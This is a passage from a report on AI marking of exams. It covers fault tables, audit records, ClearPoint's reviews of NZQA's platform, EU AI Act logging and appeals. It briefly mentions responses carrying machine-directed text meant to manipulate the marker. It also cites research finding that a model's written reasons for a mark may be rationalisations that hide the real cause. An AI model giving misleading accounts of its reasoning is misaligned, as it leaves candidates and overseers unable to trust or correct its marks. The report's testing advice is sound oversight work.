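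| Reward for length or style | Long responses gain marks over shorter ones of equal quality | Mark edited pairs with the same content | Change the training data or prompt, then test again |
| Unequal errors between groups | Different average marks for groups with the same benchmark marks | Measure errors among accepted marks in each group | Correct the marker, and have examiners mark the affected questions meanwhile |
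| Manipulation | Copied, repeated or machine-directed text | Screen with software that does not follow instructions | An examiner marks the response on its merits |
| Change over time | A shift in marks, confidence scores or referrals | Re-mark fixed benchmark responses and check this year's work | Recalibrate, or return to the last version that passed |
| System fault | A run of zeros or large disagreements in one batch | Send responses with known marks through every stage | Stop releasing results and re-mark everything since the last successful test |

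## Records, audits and appeals

A candidate may challenge a mark months after the software or an examiner gave it. By then the exam board may have replaced the software, and the examiner will not remember the response. The board therefore has to rely on its audit trail, the stored record used to reconstruct each mark, referral and change.

### What to record for each response

Anyone who reads the audit trail should be able to find out four things about any response, including responses that no examiner read.

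| Question | What the board needs to store |
|---|---|
| Why did the response get this mark? | Page images, transcript, mark scheme version, the mark on each criterion and any reason the examiner wrote |
| Why did the board refer it, or accept the machine's mark? | Confidence score, the threshold in force at the time, any flags, the provisional grade boundaries and the rule that settled the matter |
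| Who changed the mark? | Every mark in order, with the person or software that gave it, the time and the reason |
| Can the board reproduce the result? | Model and prompt versions, settings, the exact text that went into the model and its raw output |

Each record has to include the confidence threshold because it may change during marking. If a board lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 on Tuesday, a mark with a confidence of 0.87 would go to a human examiner on Monday and be accepted on Wednesday. Staff should add new entries to a record and never overwrite old ones.

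A board may be unable to reproduce a mark even if it has stored the model's version, because a supplier's update or ordinary variation between runs may change the output. The original raw output may then be the only evidence of what the model did.

Here is an invented record for a six-mark physics question. The candidate had to find the speed of a ball at the bottom of a slope.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
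| Response | Paper 2, question 7, response 048213: two page images and a transcript |
| Mark scheme | Version 3, issued 9 June |
| Software | Model 2.4, prompt 11, randomness set to zero, run P2-Q7-014 |
| Machine's mark | 12 June, 10:42. Method 0 of 3, calculation 2 of 2, unit 1 of 1. Total 3 |
| Confidence and threshold | 0.71, against a threshold of 0.85 approved on 5 June |
| Flags | None |
| Decision | Referred for low confidence |
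| Examiner's mark | 14 June, 15:08. Examiner E217, marking blind, gave the same marks. Reason: "Energy method not in scheme" |
| Mark that counted | The examiner's 3 |
| Mark scheme change | 16 June. Version 4 accepts the energy method |
| Appeal | 3 September. Reviewer E052 saw E217's marks and reason, but not the machine's mark. New mark 5, under version 4 |
| Result | Paper total rises from 57 to 59. The grade boundary is 58, so the grade changes |

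The machine and the examiner agreed, so comparing their marks would not have revealed the problem. The dates show that the board changed the mark scheme two days after E217 marked the response, and nobody rechecked the response afterwards. Without the version number, the reviewer might have attributed the new mark to an ordinary difference of judgement.

### Evidence about the whole session

The physics record shows that the confidence score was below the 0.85 threshold, but not whether that threshold was sensible. The board needs evidence about the whole exam session to judge that, and it should store this evidence separately.

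- **Validation report.** This lists the benchmark responses, any that the board left out, the formula for each statistic, and the results by question and group.
- **Threshold approval.** This names the person who approved each threshold, the test results they relied on and the time it took effect.
- **Monitoring results.** These include the random checks, the referral rates and the daily re-marking of benchmark responses. The board should also state what result would make it act.
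- **Incident log.** This gives the start and end of each fault, the runs it affected, the responses that examiners re-marked and the person who decided to release the results.

Each response's record should include the session and the run (the batch job in which the software marked it). If a fault affected one run between 10:00 and 11:30, staff can then list every response the software marked in that time.

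### An audit of New Zealand's platform

NZQA, which runs the New Zealand writing test, has twice hired the technology consultancy ClearPoint to review its marking system. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) reports on the system in autumn 2025, before live use. ClearPoint called the system an effective proof of concept but found its documentation limited. NZQA had no written procedures for tracking model versions, managing changes or returning to an earlier model. ClearPoint warned that NZQA needed better documentation to defend its marks adequately against challenges.

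One finding was that NZQA had no direct access to students' final answers, so it rebuilt them from snapshots taken at intervals of about 30 seconds to five minutes. The data did not confirm which snapshot was the final answer. A student who wrote a conclusion after the last snapshot could therefore get a mark that was fair only for the unfinished version. An examiner who re-marked the same text on appeal would not notice the problem, because the conclusion would still be missing.

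Staff also had to transfer low-confidence flags between systems by hand. If someone missed one, a response meant for an examiner could keep its machine mark. The evidence on the checks was also incomplete. In a test on 1,000 samples, every response the off-topic check flagged was off-topic (100 per cent precision), but this figure does not show how many off-topic responses the check missed.

ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026) covers the live platform after the May 2026 session. By August, NZQA had dealt with seven of the nine earlier recommendations and was working on the other two. Four people are responsible for testing and approving new model versions. A model registry now stores their approvals along with each version's history and test results, so an auditor can find out which model NZQA approved and who authorised it. The table lists the main gaps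 that could affect an appeal.

| Gap in August 2026 | Why it matters in an appeal |
|---|---|
| No way to run an earlier model version | Once a new version takes over, staff cannot repeat the marking that a student is challenging |
| Staff start and set up each run by hand | One wrong file or setting could affect every mark in the run |
| Run names contain only a date and a number | Staff could link a mark to the wrong run or model |
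| Incomplete procedures for faults and incidents | Staff may be slow to find the cause of a wrong mark or work out who else it affected |
| No named person to respond to alerts | A fault may go unnoticed between sessions, when appeals are likely to arrive |
| Staff download and clean the essays by hand | The text that the model marked may differ from what the student wrote |

Re-running the old version of the model is mainly useful for finding the cause of an error. Suppose the stored mark is 2, but the same model now gives the same text a 3. Either the settings were different or something changed the mark after the model produced it. If the model gives a 2 again, the model is the likely cause, and it may have made the same mistake on similar essays. A newer model can't be used for this check, because its 3 might only reflect its retraining. NZQA intends to retrain before each major session,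 so within months it could lose the ability to make this check.

ClearPoint recommends a simple control screen that would name each run with its date, event, model and version, log who started it, and let staff repeat old runs with the original model. ClearPoint would like NZQA to close most of these gaps before adding more models or exams. That timing is reasonable for the manual work, which matters more as the system grows, but the ability to repeat an old run already matters because even one student's appeal may depend on it.

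The report is less clear about incident procedures, which it lists among the incomplete documents even though it says elsewhere that NZQA's assessment division has an incident policy, a register and templates. Guidance for this platform seems to be missing, such as how to diagnose a fault or restart a failed run. The problem with snapshots may also remain, since ClearPoint still recommends that the outside provider deliver essays that need no reassembly.

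ClearPoint's August review relied on documents, code and interviews that NZQA supplied, and did not cover accuracy, bias or security. A board's audit should also trace individual marks. Someone outside the marking team could pick 60 responses at random and try to reconstruct each result from the records alone. If all 60 attempts succeed, the board can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of its records would fail the same test.

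### Why a model's written reason may not be the cause

Williamson cites a study by Naismith and colleagues, who warn that the reasons GPT-4 writes for its marks may be rationalisations, and that the marks may depend on "biasing features" instead. The step-by-step reasoning some models write before answering can be misleading in the same way.

An exam board can test the model's written reason for a mark by editing the response. Suppose the model gives an answer 4 out of 6, and the written reason is that the answer lacks a named example. The board adds a suitable example and has the model mark the answer again several times. If the mark stays at 4, the missing example probably wasn't what lowered it. If adding a sentence of padding instead raises the mark to 5, the written reason left out something that affected the mark.

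Other software can estimate which words most influenced a mark. Williamson reports that these estimates cannot yet explain marks satisfactorily, and that explanations from a separate model can be wrong about what caused a mark.

Under its rules, Ofqual expects exam boards in England to take account of all admissible evidence when marking, but a board can put a whole response into a model without knowing whether the model used all of it. In principle, the mark could depend only on the first half. To test for this, the board could take some responses that earned credit for material in the second half, remove that half, and check whether their marks fall.

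New Zealand's system once included an "LLM Explainer", which wrote reasons for marks. ClearPoint found in 2025 that nobody had tested it thoroughly. NZQA later dropped the explainer, having classed AI marking as medium risk and decided that it did not need to explain marks to individual students. It publishes general information about the model instead. Dropping an untested explainer was sensible, but a student who failed cannot learn from general information where they lost marks.

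After reading the response, an examiner can explain to the candidate what mark it deserves under the mark scheme, and take responsibility for that explanation. The exam board should make clear that this is the examiner's reasoning and not a description of how the software worked. It can also send the candidate their response, the mark on each criterion, and sample responses that earned slightly more and slightly less.

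For a points-based question, the board can make the software easier to explain by having it decide separately whether the response earns each point, then add up the points. Candidates can then see which points they did not get, but not the reason for each decision. Williamson describes a similar design, in which a neural network identifies features that people can understand and a simpler model turns them into a mark. This approach would be harder to use for an essay, where the mark depends on how the parts work together.

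### Legal duties in the EU

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems, including those that mark exams. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists specific items to log, such as the time of each use, only for certain biometric systems. Exam boards therefore have to choose what to log, and a log that is good enough for monitoring may lack the detail needed for an appeal. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide, *Record-Keeping*, recommends logging each use of a model and using a unique run number to reconstruct how developers produced the model.

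Suppliers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the system, such as exam boards. Both periods must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change them.

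Six months is too short a time to keep an exam's logs. In the physics example, the board could delete the log on 12 December, when an appeal that began in September might still be with the regulator. A board should keep the records until every appeal has ended, then delete personal data it no longer needs. Its contract should also give it access to any logs the supplier holds. Suppliers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, according to a guide by the software company Flux Point Studios.

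Under Article 26, a board must tell candidates that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The board must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions for use may create certain risks defined in the Act. If the board finds a serious incident, it must tell the supplier immediately, and then the authorities.

Candidates may also have a right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, as an exam result can, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

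This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions takes priority. If so, Article 86 would matter most for results that combine machine and examiner marks, because the GDPR right may not cover them.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. Telling candidates only that AI helped to mark their exam would not meet that standard. They would at least need to know which marks came from software and how they scored on each criterion.

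### Working through an appeal

Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, warned MPs that appeals would be harder if AI did the primary marking. He said that candidates should be able to have a different person look at their work. The House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that he also asked what one mistake would mean for everyone else marked by the same software: "Are they all wrong, even if they have not asked for a review?" Ofqual says that much more work remains to be done on how reviews of AI marking would operate.

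The existing review process can stay much as it is for responses that an examiner marked. The reviewer does not need to see the machine's mark.

When a candidate appeals, reviewers normally leave a defensible mark alone because a trained examiner chose it. That reason does not apply to a response marked only by machine, which also has no examiner's notes in the margin. An examiner should therefore mark the response afresh.

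1. Stop any deletion of the response's records.
2. Check for missing pages, errors in the transcript, an old mark scheme or a mistake in adding up.
3. Have an examiner mark the response from the page images, without seeing the machine's mark.
4. Use the examiner's mark, unless it would change the grade. In that case, a senior examiner looks at both marks, without knowing which came from the machine, and decides.
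5. Tell the candidate the result, the reason for it and what the software did.

More software could not replace the examiner in England, because the Ofqual definition that Gateway Qualifications quotes requires a person for reviews too.

As with the Texas re-marks, a changed mark does not prove that the software is faulty. Suppose the machine and an examiner are equally accurate on a 20-mark essay, each with errors that have a standard deviation of 2.4 marks. The examiner's mark will be at least two marks higher than the machine's about a third of the time, and at least two marks lower just as often.

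### When to look for similar cases

The answer to Bauckham's question depends on why the mark was wrong. If two markers merely judged an essay differently, the board can correct that mark and count the case in its monitoring. If the reviewer finds a cause that could have affected other responses, such as a misread symbol or an outdated mark scheme, the board should look for those responses.

In the physics example, the cause was the late change to the mark scheme. Suppose 41,000 of 100,000 responses were marked under version 3. Staff search the transcripts of those responses for the energy method and find 620 that used it but got no method marks. Examiners could re-mark them in about 21 hours at two minutes each. The search has to include responses that examiners marked, since E217 followed the same outdated scheme as the software.

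The search will probably miss some cases, for instance where the transcript is poor, so examiners could check a random 500 of the other 40,380 responses. If they find none, the board can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 240 remain.

An unusually high number of successful appeals on one question can be a warning even before anyone has found a cause. If about 10 per cent of appeals succeed on most questions, but 12 out of 40 succeed on one, the probability of a result that high by chance is less than one in 1,000. The board should then have examiners blind mark a random sample of the responses the machine marked on that question. As the Massachusetts fault showed, the board should not wait for every affected candidate to complain.

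When the search finds candidates who lost marks, the board should correct their results whether or not they appealed. Candidates who gained marks by mistake are a harder case, because some may already have accepted a college place based on their grade. The board should publish its rule for these candidates before results day, so that it does not have to decide on one when it already knows who would lose.
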